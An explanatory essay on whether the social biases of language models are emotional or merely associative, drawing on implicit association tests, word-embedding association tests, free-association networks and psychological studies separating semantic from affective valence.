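# Are the biases of language models affective or only structural?

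## What is being claimed about human and model bias?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to predict text. They link social groups with traits and roles in ways that resemble human stereotypes, such as women with gentleness or men with ambition. A person who is biased against a group often dislikes or fears it as well. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) suggested that the biases of language models largely lack this emotional component. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, they compared the word associations of people with those of three models, Mistral, Llama3 and Haiku. They wrote that human biases often have evaluative and affective components, whereas the biases of language models are "largely structural and probabilistic in nature".

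An evaluative bias is a tendency to treat or judge one group as better or worse than another, and an affective bias involves emotion. A structural bias is only a pattern in which concepts are associated and how strongly. "Probabilistic" means that the strength of a link depends on how likely the words are to occur together. The claim is one sentence in the paper's discussion, hedged with "suggests", "often" and "largely". It is based on the words that lie between a gender word and a trait word in networks of associations. The paper's main purpose was to introduce a method for measuring bias, so the claim is better read as an interpretation than as the result of a test designed to settle the question.

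If the claim is true, a full list of the links between group words and other words, with their strengths, would completely describe a model's bias. Researchers would not need to look for a general disfavour that appears even in tasks where no particular stereotype applies. Correction would also be simpler in principle, because a general tendency to judge a group as worse could outlast the removal of any particular link. Developers could select training text more carefully or weaken the offending links, and Abramski and colleagues propose that future work test remedies of this kind. Remedies that work on people's feelings, such as friendly contact between groups, would have no obvious counterpart in a model. "Prejudice" would also be the wrong word for what models have, since psychologists generally reserve it for an attitude or feeling towards a group. The biases would still be harmful, since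 a program that ranks women's job applications lower because of a link between men and engineering harms the applicants as much as an employer's dislike would.

### What a language model learns from text

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, called pretraining, they collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The program takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the true continuation would receive a slightly higher probability next time. In symbols, the procedure reduces the average over the whole text of

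−log P(next token | preceding tokens).

The loss is close to zero when the model gave the actual next token a probability close to one, and it grows large as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose that in the training text the words "the nurse said that" are followed by "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. The model's average loss is then lowest when it gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1. Most openings appear too rarely for real models to learn them separately, so the models have to generalise from similar ones, but the principle is the same. This procedure doesn't require the model to approve or disapprove of nurses or women, which is the intuitive case for calling model biases probabilistic.

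The regularity in the example is a form of co-occurrence, which means how often words appear near each other, or in similar surroundings, in text. "Nurse" and "hospital" often share a sentence. "Nurse" and "midwife" may share one less often, but much the same words surround both. Researchers who measure the direct kind usually count how often two words fall within a few words of each other and compare the count with what chance would produce. One common measure, pointwise mutual information, is

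log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two words together and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. It is zero if the words turn up together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. A language model does not store a table of such values. To predict text well, though, it has to absorb much of the same information, along with a good deal about word order and wider context.

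Text also records what people think of one another. Writers who despise a group put its name near insults, and a model can learn that pattern the same way it learns the one about nurses. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), which deals with errors in decision-making rather than social bias, argues that models copy human behaviour from their training text even where the text explicitly labels the behaviour as biased. If so, a scientific article documenting a bias could help to produce it in a model. The contrast between "evaluative" and "structural" leaves unclear whether a learned trace of other people's contempt counts as an evaluation by the model.

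After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further as an assistant. They typically start with example conversations with good replies. The model then produces several replies to the same request, and people, or another model following written guidelines, judge which are better. Further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Developers use this stage partly to discourage the model from insulting people or endorsing stereotypes.

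An assistant's associations no longer reflect its pretraining text alone, because later training may have weakened some of them or pushed them the other way. Its training also includes judgements of better and worse, although these are about replies and not social groups. Describing language models as pure predictors of text is therefore more accurate for pretraining than for the finished assistant.

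### Stereotype and prejudice

A stereotype is a link between a social group and a trait or role. Prejudice is how someone regards or feels about the group. OpenStax's *Prejudice and Discrimination*, part of a free psychology textbook, illustrates the difference with supporters of the New York Yankees, a baseball team. "Yankees fans are arrogant and obnoxious" is a stereotype, a belief about the group's members. "I hate Yankees fans; they make me angry" expresses prejudice. Discrimination is conduct, such as refusing to hire a Yankees fan. Noba's *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, a teaching module from Princeton University, makes the same distinction between cognitive, emotional and behavioural bias.

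A person can have either the belief or the feeling without the other. Someone may assume that older people are slow and still be very fond of them, or may recoil from a group without any definite idea of what its members are like. In practice the two are hard to separate, because words for traits can also be criticisms. In the textbook's example, "arrogant" and "obnoxious" are both, so the stereotype of the fans is already negative before anyone gets angry. This positive or negative quality is called valence. "Holiday" has positive valence and "funeral" has negative valence, whether one means what people know about these things or how they feel about them.

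In these terms, Abramski and colleagues attribute to language models something close to stereotypes without prejudice. But many stereotypes consist of strongly positive or negative words. A program could link a group with "obnoxious" purely because the group's name and that word appear together in text, and its output would still disparage the group.

### Explicit and implicit bias

Psychologists also distinguish biases that people state from biases that show only indirectly. According to OpenStax, explicit attitudes are conscious and controllable, while implicit attitudes are unconscious and uncontrollable. Someone may sincerely believe that men and women make equally good doctors and still prefer a male doctor without noticing it.

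Not all specialists accept that definition. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) recommend using "implicit" to describe measures that are indirect. They cite memory research from the early 1990s which argued that an indirect measure cannot serve as a pure indicator of unconscious processes, nor a direct measure as a pure indicator of conscious ones. Other psychologists use "implicit" as a synonym for "automatic". According to Greenwald and colleagues, the measurement-based definition has the advantage that researchers can agree much more easily on whether a measure is direct than on how automatic the underlying mental process is.

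That definition is also easier to apply to language models, since it does not require deciding whether a model has an unconscious or a conscious mind. Asking a chatbot whether women are worse at science is a direct measure. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an indirect one, the LLM Word Association Test. The test gives a model words such as "home", "career", "art" and "science" and has it assign each to one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, without asking for an opinion about men and women. An assistant could learn to give an egalitarian answer to the direct question and still assign "science" to Ben. Bai and colleagues also measure decisions, because they hold that implicit bias in a model matters mainly if it affects what the model decides.

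### How the implicit association test works

The model of most such methods is the implicit association test (IAT), which infers the strength of a person's associations from sorting speed. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced it, and one of their illustrations uses flowers and insects. A participant sits at a computer and sorts words into categories as they appear, pressing one key with the left hand and another with the right. The standard version has seven blocks:

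| Block | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (practice) | flower | insect |
| 2 (practice) | pleasant | unpleasant |
| 3 and 4 | flower or pleasant | insect or unpleasant |
| 5 (practice) | insect | flower |
| 6 and 7 | insect or pleasant | flower or unpleasant |

In the combined blocks, flower and insect names alternate with pleasant and unpleasant words. In blocks 3 and 4, a participant presses the left key for both "tulip" and "happiness". In blocks 6 and 7, "tulip" shares a key with unpleasant words. Most people find this pairing harder and slow down. The participant only has to sort each word correctly and never reports liking flowers.

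The score depends on the difference in average speed between the two combined tasks. Researchers divide the difference by a measure of how much that person's response times vary, so that generally slow or erratic responders do not get extreme scores for that reason alone:

D = (mean time in one combined task − mean time in the other) / standard deviation of response times.

If someone averages 700 milliseconds when flowers and pleasant words share a key and 850 when insects and pleasant words do, and the standard deviation is 300, D is 0.5. The standard scoring rules discard any response that takes more than ten seconds. They also exclude anyone who answers more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, because people who respond that fast are usually pressing keys without reading.

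Researchers infer that the categories paired in the faster task are more strongly associated. To study bias, they replace flowers and insects with two social groups. The result is always a comparison between the two groups. Faster sorting when young faces are paired with pleasant words indicates a more favourable association with the young than with the old, but the person may associate both favourably. A score of zero conventionally means no preference, though some critics place the neutral point elsewhere. Part of the delay may also come from the effort of switching between sorting rules. Single scores are noisy too. Greenwald and colleagues put the average correlation between two sittings of the test at 0.50, which is high enough for comparing groups of people but too low for diagnosing an individual.

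What an IAT measures depends on the words paired with the groups. With "pleasant" and "unpleasant", it measures an attitude, which Greenwald and colleagues define as the association of a concept with valence. With "career" and "family", it measures a stereotype. Greenwald and colleagues advise that stereotype tests use contrasting attributes that do not also differ in valence. A test that pairs men and women with "strong" and "weak", for example, could reflect a preference for one sex as easily as a belief about which is stronger. The IAT can therefore separate stereotype from evaluation, at least roughly. It does not separate evaluation from emotion, because a quick key press may reflect a feeling about a group or only a well-learned association between its name and bad things.

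### Free association

Reaction times are of little use for comparing people with language models, because the time a model takes to produce a word depends largely on hardware and the length of the text. Free association avoids this problem. The researcher gives a cue word, and the respondent answers with the first words that come to mind. In an example from *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2026), someone given the cue "doctor" might reply "sick", "cure" and "hospital".

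One person's answers are weak evidence of how strong an association is, so researchers repeat the task many times. The Small World of Words, a collection of English free associations, used roughly 12,000 cues. Participants gave three responses to a cue, and each cue came up about a hundred times, for about three million responses. If thirty people answer "doctor" with "hospital" and two answer with "golf", the link to "hospital" is stronger. Researchers can give a language model the same task by prompting it with a cue repeatedly. Because a model's word choice is usually partly random, its replies vary, and their frequencies can also be used to measure the strength of an association. The answers of people and models then have the same form, and researchers can turn either set into a network of words.

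Free associations only partly match the co-occurrence of words in text. People quickly think of "yellow" when they read "banana", although writers seldom mention the colour of an ordinary banana. People can also draw on experience that was never written down. A language model learns from text, including people's descriptions of their experience, so a person and a model may have learned the same association from different sources.

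In this task, as in the IAT, respondents are never asked for an opinion about a group. If they answer "nurse" with "woman" far more often than with "man", the pattern reveals a stereotype that they might reject if asked about it directly, but not why the word came to mind. A person who answers the name of a minority with "dangerous" may be afraid of its members, or may have remembered a headline they thought unfair.

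## What would make a bias evaluative, affective or structural?

People and language models can give the same word association for quite different reasons. To decide whether any of them has an evaluative bias, one has to separate four things that people mean by "bias". A shopkeeper's attitude to teenagers can illustrate them:

| What the bias involves | In the shopkeeper |
|---|---|
| A bare link between concepts | "Teenager" brings "skateboard" to mind |
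| Semantic valence: stored knowledge that something counts as good or bad | The shopkeeper knows that people in the trade consider teenagers bad news |
| A disposition to favour or disfavour in judgement and choice | The shopkeeper turns down teenage applicants more often than equally suitable adults |
| An affective response | The shopkeeper's heart rate changes and face tightens when teenagers walk in |

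These often occur together, but they don't have to. Someone may associate teenagers with the word "skateboard", which is neither praise nor criticism. A shopkeeper may know that teenagers have a bad reputation in the trade, think it undeserved and hire them gladly. Another may reject teenage applicants out of habit, without any emotional reaction to them. A third may tense up whenever teenagers come in, notice it, and take care to interview them fairly.

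The bare link corresponds to a structural bias, the disposition corresponds to an evaluative bias, and the emotional response corresponds to an affective bias. Semantic valence is harder to classify because it is stored information, like a link, but the information is about what is good and bad. Much of the disagreement about language models depends on how one classifies semantic valence.

Whether anyone consciously feels anything is a separate question. *Semantic and Affective Representations of Valence* (Hamzani, Mazar and colleagues, 2019) defines feelings as the conscious experience of affect. It treats them as one component of an affective response, along with changes in the face and body and tendencies to act. A researcher could therefore find a state inside a model that works somewhat like fear and still not know whether the model feels afraid. Word association networks provide no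 evidence on this, because they record only which words people or models produced, not what the human respondents felt while typing.

### Knowing that something is bad and feeling bad

Psychologists use "valence" both for how an event makes someone feel and for the person's knowledge of whether it is good or bad. *Dissociating Affective and Semantic Valence* (Itkes, Kimchi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with Aristippus and Socrates watching a television report of a car accident. Aristippus responds with fear, which shows in his face and body. Socrates says to himself "this is terrible" but has no emotional response. Affective valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a response like Aristippus's feels. Socrates's reaction involves only semantic valence, the general knowledge that car accidents are bad. Such knowledge is useful even without the emotion. For example, parents can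 teach a child to wash an apple before eating it without feeling afraid of contamination each time.

Outside such stories, feelings and knowledge are hard to observe separately, because most things that people know to be bad also make them feel bad. Itkes and colleagues used repetition to distinguish them. A feeling is a reaction to an event and tends to fade when the event keeps recurring. Knowledge should last longer, since someone who has washed five apples still knows that the sixth may be dirty.

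In their first experiment, 50 students at the University of Haifa looked at 36 pictures, of which a third were pleasant (cute animals, children, dancing), a third unpleasant (injuries, abused animals, funerals) and a third neutral. Half the students rated their own feelings about each picture. The other half rated how positive or negative the content was, and were told to leave their feelings out of it. Everyone then saw the pictures fourteen more times without rating them. On the sixteenth viewing, they rated the pictures again, mixed in with 36 new ones. Electrodes recorded heart rate and the activity of two facial muscles, one that pulls the mouth into a smile and one that draws the brows into a frown.

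Afterwards the students did an affective Simon task, which measures how much the meaning of a picture interferes with an unrelated answer. They had to say "positive" when a picture showed an animal and "negative" when it showed a human, or the reverse. The correct answer did not depend on whether the picture was pleasant, but saying "positive" to a picture of an abused animal is harder than saying it to a picture of a cute one. The students took 761 milliseconds on average when the required word clashed with the picture and 728 when it matched. Itkes and colleagues treated this delay as a sign of semantic valence, because the clash arises as soon as a person recognises that the picture shows something bad.

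| Measure | Kind of valence | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of own feelings | Affective | Weaker for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures |
| Smiling muscle | Affective | Responded less to pleasant pictures |
| Frowning muscle | Affective | Relaxed less at pleasant pictures; no significant drop in frowning at unpleasant ones |
| Heart rate | Affective | Slowed less at unpleasant pictures; no significant change for pleasant ones |
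| Ratings of content | Semantic | No significant change for pleasant pictures; slightly more negative for unpleasant ones |
| Delay in the Simon task | Semantic | No significant difference between repeated and new pictures |

Students in the feelings group reported no feeling for 10% of the pleasant pictures at first and for 22% by the sixteenth viewing, while the group that rated content gave neutral ratings to about 3% both times. New pictures produced stronger feelings again, so the students had not simply grown tired of the task. The slowing of the heart at unpleasant pictures had also disappeared by the sixteenth viewing and returned with new pictures.

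The ratings also show why a single measurement can't distinguish feeling from knowledge. On first viewing, the average feeling and content ratings of the pictures had a correlation of 0.97, so one could have replaced the other. But the changes in the two ratings between the first and last viewing had a correlation of only 0.19. Changes in the activity of the frowning muscle correlated with changes in reported feeling (−0.36) but not with changes in the content ratings (0.05).

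The switch to the Simon task might have revived the students' feelings, so the delay could have been emotional after all. Itkes and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 30 new students saw the repeated pictures within the Simon task itself. They also varied the spoken words, using "good" and "bad" or "happy" and "sad" in some rounds, because a word repeated too often starts to lose its meaning. On a scale from −8 to 8, average feelings weakened from −3.91 to −3.25 for the unpleasant pictures and from 3.00 to 2.57 for the pleasant ones, but the delay did not shrink.

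This is good evidence that what people know about a thing's value and what they feel about it can change separately. It is weaker evidence about what any one measure reflects, because Itkes and colleagues decided in advance that the Simon delay reflected knowledge, and a very fast emotional reaction that resists repetition would have produced the same result. The feelings also weakened without disappearing. The pictures showed animals and everyday or distressing events, so the results don't show how far people's biases against social groups consist of feeling, which would have to be tested separately.

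The experiments are a reason to use the word "affective" carefully. Itkes and colleagues point out that many tasks labelled emotional only require people to classify things as positive or negative, which they can do from knowledge. Even when people are asked directly about their feelings, their answers partly reflect what they know. Hamzani and colleagues compared people who had learned to separate feelings from knowledge before reporting their feelings with people who reported only knowledge. The reports of feeling better predicted facial muscle activity, heart rate and the electrical response of the skin. Reports from a third group, who were asked for their feelings without having the difference explained, fell in between.

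### An argument from co-occurrence

Abramski and colleagues did not offer a general argument for their conclusion about language models. The intuition that makes it plausible has a simple form, however:

1. Language models learn only from the co-occurrence of words in text.
2. Nothing that a system learns from co-occurrence alone is evaluative.
3. Therefore the biases of language models are not evaluative.

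The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise about how models learn is roughly right for pretraining but not for finished assistants. A defender of the argument could answer that an assistant's associations with social groups still come mainly from text.

The premise that co-occurrence teaches nothing evaluative matters more, because if it is false, the argument fails even for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. Researchers can test this premise on a much simpler kind of program that learns only from co-occurrence.

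### The Word Embedding Association Test

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Words that appear in similar contexts have arrows that point in similar directions. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) studied an embedding called GloVe, which uses 300 numbers for each word. Its developers built it from 840 billion tokens of web text by counting which words occur together within a ten-word window.

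The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Caliskan and colleagues put this similarity in the place of reaction time in the IAT. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, by their closeness to two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The score of a single word w is

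s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B.

It is positive if w is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y.

Here is an example with two flowers, two insects and invented similarities:

| Word | Average similarity to pleasant words | Average similarity to unpleasant words | s |
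|---|---|---|---|
| Tulip | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Clover | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bee | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Maggot | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.30. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.19, gives a d of about 1.6. The highest possible value is 2, reached only if all the flowers share one score and all the insects another. To judge whether chance could explain a difference, Caliskan and colleagues considered the ways of dividing the same target words into two equal groups. The p-value is the share of those divisions that give a larger difference than the original grouping.

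They took their word lists from earlier research on people. The pleasant words included "caress", "sunrise" and "friend", and the unpleasant ones "vomit", "murder" and "poison". In every row below, the group on the left was closer to the pleasant words:

| Comparison | d in the embedding | d in people (IAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | 1.53 | 1.66 |
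| European American and African American names | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Young and old people's names | 1.21 | 1.42 |

The sizes in the two columns are not comparable, because the IAT measures variation among people and the WEAT measures variation among words. Caliskan and colleagues also tested the names from a field experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés. The résumés were identical apart from the applicants' names, and those with European American names were 50% more likely to lead to an interview. In the embedding, the European American names were again closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. This shows that the text contained a difference in valence between the same groups of names that employers treated differently, but not that using the embedding would have led to anyone being rejected.

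GloVe has no senses, yet Caliskan and colleagues list the "visceral pleasantness of flowers" among the things it encodes. In a blog post about the work, Bryson (2017) concluded that a system can pick up visceral facts about the world from the regularities of language alone. Bryson added that the team had not tested exactly that, but that it was implied by their finding the same associations that people have.

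Closeness to unpleasant words may be only another link between words and not a negative evaluation. Hospitals probably appear near "sickness" and "death" more often than casinos do, yet people think well of hospitals. The unpleasant words used to test the résumé names included "poverty" and "jail", so some of the difference between the names could reflect reports about hardship and not contempt. But Caliskan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a shorter list, whose unpleasant words mostly express plain condemnation, such as "terrible", "horrible", "nasty" and "awful", and the effect size was still 1.28. An association with words like these probably contains some information about good and bad.

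The exact sizes deserve less trust, because *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes a 2019 proof that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. An earlier version of the study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), also reports large effects in a second embedding built from news articles, but it used the same formula, so it can't correct for the overestimate. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used larger lists of emotional words and again found European American names more pleasant. It found no clear difference in sentiment between male and female names, even though the same embedding linked many occupations with one gender. The embedding thus associated gender with occupation without a general preference for either sex, while its racial associations favoured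 European American names.

The premise that models learn nothing evaluative from co-occurrence is therefore false if semantic valence counts as evaluative. It may still be true if "evaluative" requires a disposition or an emotional response, since an embedding on its own only stores numbers.

### How a bias can be structural and evaluative at once

"Structural" describes how a mind or a program holds information, as links of different strengths, while "evaluative" describes what the information is. A bias can therefore be both, just as a restaurant guide in a spreadsheet consists entirely of rows and columns but can have a column of ratings. A bias made up entirely of links is evaluative if they connect a group with a word like "nasty" rather than a neutral one like "skateboard". This is true even if the links are probabilistic, because a complete list of them would still include those between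 groups and disparaging words.

The contrast is also hard to apply to people, who learn part of what they know about social groups from language. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues proposed that researchers should first check whether absorbing regularities in language is enough to explain a case of human prejudice, and look for more complex causes only if it is not. Bryson stressed that the study had shown only that children could learn prejudice this way, not that they do. If they do, anyone who holds that nothing evaluative can be learned from co-occurrence would have to call this part of human prejudice merely structural too. To avoid that conclusion, a defender of this view has to say what people add to the associations they have learned. The natural candidates are that people act on them and that people feel something.

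### What defenders of the claim can still say

A better version of the claim is therefore that language models' associations have semantic valence, but the models lack the disposition to disfavour a group, the affective response, or both. The WEAT results are compatible with this. So is the method of Abramski and colleagues, who score how positive the words associated with a group are and so already assume that a model's associations can have semantic valence.

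The claim that language models have no affective response is the easier one to defend. A language model has no heart or facial muscles, so the bodily measures in the Haifa experiments can't be applied to it. Internal states could still play a comparable role, and researchers have looked for them in models, but word associations don't imply that such states exist.

The absence of a disposition would matter more to the people whom models assess, but the argument from co-occurrence gives no reason to expect that absence. Text records decisions as well as descriptions. If the training text contains many examples of employers rejecting a certain kind of applicant, a model can learn to continue a new application with a rejection. The model then gives that continuation as advice when an employer asks whether to interview someone.

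Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe how stored valence can turn into a judgement in a far simpler system, a deliberately crude program for rating film reviews. The program scores each word by how close it is to a set of positive words and a set of negative ones, then adds up the scores. Suppose one actor's name scores 0.2 and another's −0.1. If a critic praises both actors in identical words, the program rates the second review 0.3 lower. Since European American names are closer to pleasant words in the embedding than African American names are, the program would tend to give lower ratings to reviews that mention African American actors.

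That program has an evaluative bias in the full sense because it tends to judge one group as worse, yet no one would say it has emotions. It took the valence from the embedding and applied the programmer's rule, which was simple addition. A language model is much more complicated, and it might store the same valence but ignore it when assessing a job applicant, or it might have learned in training to compensate for it. Only evidence about its judgements can show whether it does either.

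### Two test cases

For a moderator who deletes slurs from a website all day, a slur is strongly linked to the group it targets and to the insults that usually accompany it. The moderator also knows that the word expresses contempt, which is semantic valence. After some years the moderator may feel nothing on reading it, much as the students' reactions to the same pictures faded. The moderator's decisions go against the people who use the slur, not against the group. In a free association task, though, the moderator might give the same responses to the slur as someone who uses it in earnest.

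The case shows that semantic valence is ambiguous, because word associations may look the same whether a person counts a group as bad or only knows that other people do. Bryson gives the example of the left hand. In the IAT, people find it much easier to pair the left hand with bad things and the right hand with good things than the reverse, although almost no one in Europe has believed for centuries that the left side of the body is bad. African Americans also tend to associate European American names more easily with pleasant words, though less strongly than European Americans do. Bryson suggests that this probably reflects which group dominates the culture. An assistant that has to recognise and refuse insults needs the same kind of knowledge as the moderator, so we should expect some negative associations even in a model with no tendency to treat the group worse.

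A printed lexicon of word valence contains knowledge of valence and nothing else. Abramski and colleagues took their valence ratings from such a list, in which people had scored words from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). A printed copy would have a low number next to "funeral", but it would not avoid funerals or react to them. If it gave low numbers to the names of ethnic groups, readers could fairly call it biased, meaning that it records the bias of the people who scored the words or that it would do harm in use.

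In the defenders' version of the claim, a language model is like this book. The comparison works reasonably well when researchers only collect the model's word associations, because they are reading stored content. It works less well when the model ranks applicants or recommends a sentence for an offender, because the model produces the ranking or recommendation itself, while a book leaves its reader to decide what to do with its numbers.

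## How far are human biases affective?

Abramski and colleagues contrast language models with people, whose biases they describe as often evaluative and affective. If automatic human bias were also mostly associative, the contrast would be much smaller. Some people openly hate or fear certain groups. It is less clear how much feeling is involved in the biases that indirect tests detect, which are the human biases most like word associations. Psychologists have tried to find out by measuring evaluation and stereotyping separately, scanning people's brains, and giving volunteers a drug that dampens bodily arousal.

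### Separating evaluation from stereotype

Most tests mix evaluation with stereotype, because so many stereotypes are unflattering. In *Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Race Bias*, Amodio and Devine (2006) tried to measure the two separately. They expected stereotypes to affect what people think someone is like or can do, and evaluations to affect how close people want to be to that person.

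In the study, 151 white American students took two IATs, both with photographs of black and white men. The evaluative IAT combined the faces with pleasant words such as "rainbow" and unpleasant ones such as "vomit". The stereotyping IAT combined them with "mental" words such as "genius" and "physical" words such as "athletic", since a common American stereotype is that black people are more athletic and less intelligent than white people. Intelligence and athleticism are both good qualities, so this test should depend little on liking. Ratings from 39 other students mostly supported this. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave the mental words 7.06 on average and the physical words 6.22, compared with 7.93 for the pleasant words and 1.75 for the unpleasant ones.

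On average the students showed both biases, with a score (D) of 0.51 on the evaluative test and 0.17 on the stereotyping test. But the correlation between the two scores was only 0.06, so a student who quickly paired black faces with unpleasant words was hardly more likely than others to pair them quickly with physical ones.

Two smaller experiments related the scores to behaviour. In one, 36 students read an essay with some spelling and grammatical errors. An accompanying form described the writer as a 19-year-old African American man. The students rated his character and said how much they would like to know him. In the other, students took the IATs several weeks before a session in which they expected to work with a partner called Darnell Stewart or Tyrone Washington. They predicted how well he would do on questions about maths, language, sports and popular culture. Then they took a seat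 in a row of eight chairs, one of which held his coat and backpack. There was no partner, and the experimenter secretly noted where they sat. Only 21 students completed both sessions with usable data.

The table gives the change in each outcome, in standard deviations, for an increase of one standard deviation in one IAT score while the other stays the same:

| Outcome | Stereotyping IAT | Evaluative IAT |
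|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical ratings of the writer | 0.39 | −0.23 |
| Wish to befriend the writer | 0.01 | −0.32 |
| Stereotypical expectations of the partner | 0.47 | −0.25 |
| Distance from the partner's belongings | −0.09 | 0.44 |

The stereotyping score predicted judgements about the man, and the evaluative score predicted how far the students kept away from him. However, the friendship result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the seating result was borderline.

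The samples are too small to show that the other effects are absent. With 21 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be significant, so the experiment would usually fail to detect a moderate one. Amodio and Devine reply that low statistical power can't explain the pattern, because each null result appeared next to a significant one. That reply is weak, since in a small sample chance can easily decide which of two moderate effects reaches significance. The coefficients are better support, because they were close to zero or in the opposite direction where Amodio and Devine predicted no effect.

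The low correlation between the two IATs needs a similar caution. Given the size of the sample, the data are compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.22, and noise in the tests makes the measured figure smaller than the real one:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

If both tests have a reliability of 0.50, the figure from Greenwald and colleagues, a measured correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.44. The experiment is therefore evidence against a very close connection between people's stable levels of evaluation and stereotyping, but it is consistent with a moderate one.

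Even so, these results are the best reason to think that a person's evaluation of a group doesn't consist only of the stereotypes they hold about it. The students who sat further away were not the ones who expected their partner to fail at maths. However, assessing job applicants, as some employers ask language models to do, is more like rating an essay than choosing a chair, and in people, stereotypes seemed to matter more for the essay ratings.

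The experiments are weaker evidence about emotion. Amodio and Devine called the evaluative test affective because of brain research, but they did not record anyone's heart rate or facial muscle activity. A student could have kept away from the partner out of unease, or because of an unemotional expectation that he would be poor company.

### One kind of association or two

Amodio and Devine concluded that the mind holds two kinds of implicit association, one for emotion and one for meaning. The rival view is that there is only one kind, and that a group linked to a trait is normally also linked to the trait's valence.

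Some details of the experiments favour the rival view. Before settling on mental and physical words, Amodio and Devine tried tests based on the stereotypes that African Americans are poor, hostile and lazy. They dropped all three because each was too strongly related to evaluation. That was a sensible way to get clean measures, but it means that the correlation of 0.06 describes an unusually neutral part of a stereotype that is otherwise mostly openly negative.

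The stereotyping IAT also predicted more than it was designed to measure. It contained words about sport, rhythm and study, yet students with higher scores judged the essay's writer more harshly, as more "lazy", "dishonest" and "unintelligent" and less "trustworthy". Amodio and Devine attribute this to the central part of a stereotype activating the rest of it. But if thinking of black people as athletic also brings "dishonest" to mind, it is hard to regard the stereotype as free of evaluation.

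Someone who thinks there are two kinds of bias can answer that separate systems may still work together most of the time, which Amodio and Devine accept. Telling the systems apart therefore requires unusual cases. Amodio and Devine cite research on patients with damage to the amygdala, a small brain structure important for learning fear. These patients no longer had the normal bodily response to a signal that something unpleasant was coming, but their semantic associations were intact. Mice are the opposite case, since they easily learn to fear a signal but have no language in which to store its meaning.

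These cases show that emotional learning and knowledge can occur without each other, but not that they do so in ordinary biases against social groups. Someone who believes there is only one kind of association could accept that brain damage splits it and still hold that, in a healthy person, "hostile" always evokes a little alarm.

Amodio and Devine also use the two-system theory to suggest that people learn implicit evaluations faster than stereotypes and unlearn them more slowly. This is compatible with the picture-viewing experiments by Itkes and colleagues, even though feelings faded and knowledge lasted in those experiments, because reacting less to a picture on its sixteenth showing is not the same as unlearning what it means. For example, a person may stop flinching at a photograph of a snake but still be frightened by the next snake.

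This dispute affects how far language models could resemble people in their biases. If there are two kinds of association, a model could have much the same stereotypes as a person and lack only the prejudice. If there is one kind, human stereotypes always involve some feeling, and a model without feelings would have something different even if it gave the same word associations.

### What the amygdala adds

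The best-known evidence for emotion in automatic racial bias comes from brain scans. In *Performance on Indirect Measures of Race Evaluation Predicts Amygdala Activation* (2000), Phelps, O'Connor and colleagues studied white Americans as they looked at faces of unfamiliar black and white men. The task did not require them to think about race. According to MIT News' *Student helps explore neural basis of racial evaluation*, the 14 participants only had to press a button to indicate whether each picture was the same as the one before.

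Afterwards the participants took an IAT, answered a questionnaire about their racial attitudes and did a startle test, in which they looked at the faces while sudden loud noises made them blink and electrodes measured how hard they blinked. People tend to startle more when looking at something they regard as negative. The participants whose amygdala responded more to black faces than to white ones also tended to have a larger racial bias on the IAT and to startle more while looking at black faces. Their answers to the questionnaire did not correlate with the amygdala response.

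The startle blink is a bodily reaction that does not require participants to classify anything as good or bad, so it links the amygdala response to something closer to emotion than a key press. But the link is a correlation across individuals in a very small group. The same patterns did not appear when 12 other white participants saw famous, well-liked black and white people. Phelps and colleagues concluded that the responses reflect a culture's evaluations of social groups, modified by individual experience, and warned against using such measures to detect hidden racism in individuals.

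In *Separable Neural Components in the Processing of Black and White Faces*, the amygdala responded more to black than to white faces when people saw them for 30 milliseconds. At 525 milliseconds, the difference was much smaller, and frontal areas involved in control were more active. One interpretation is that people have a quick emotional response and then regulate it.

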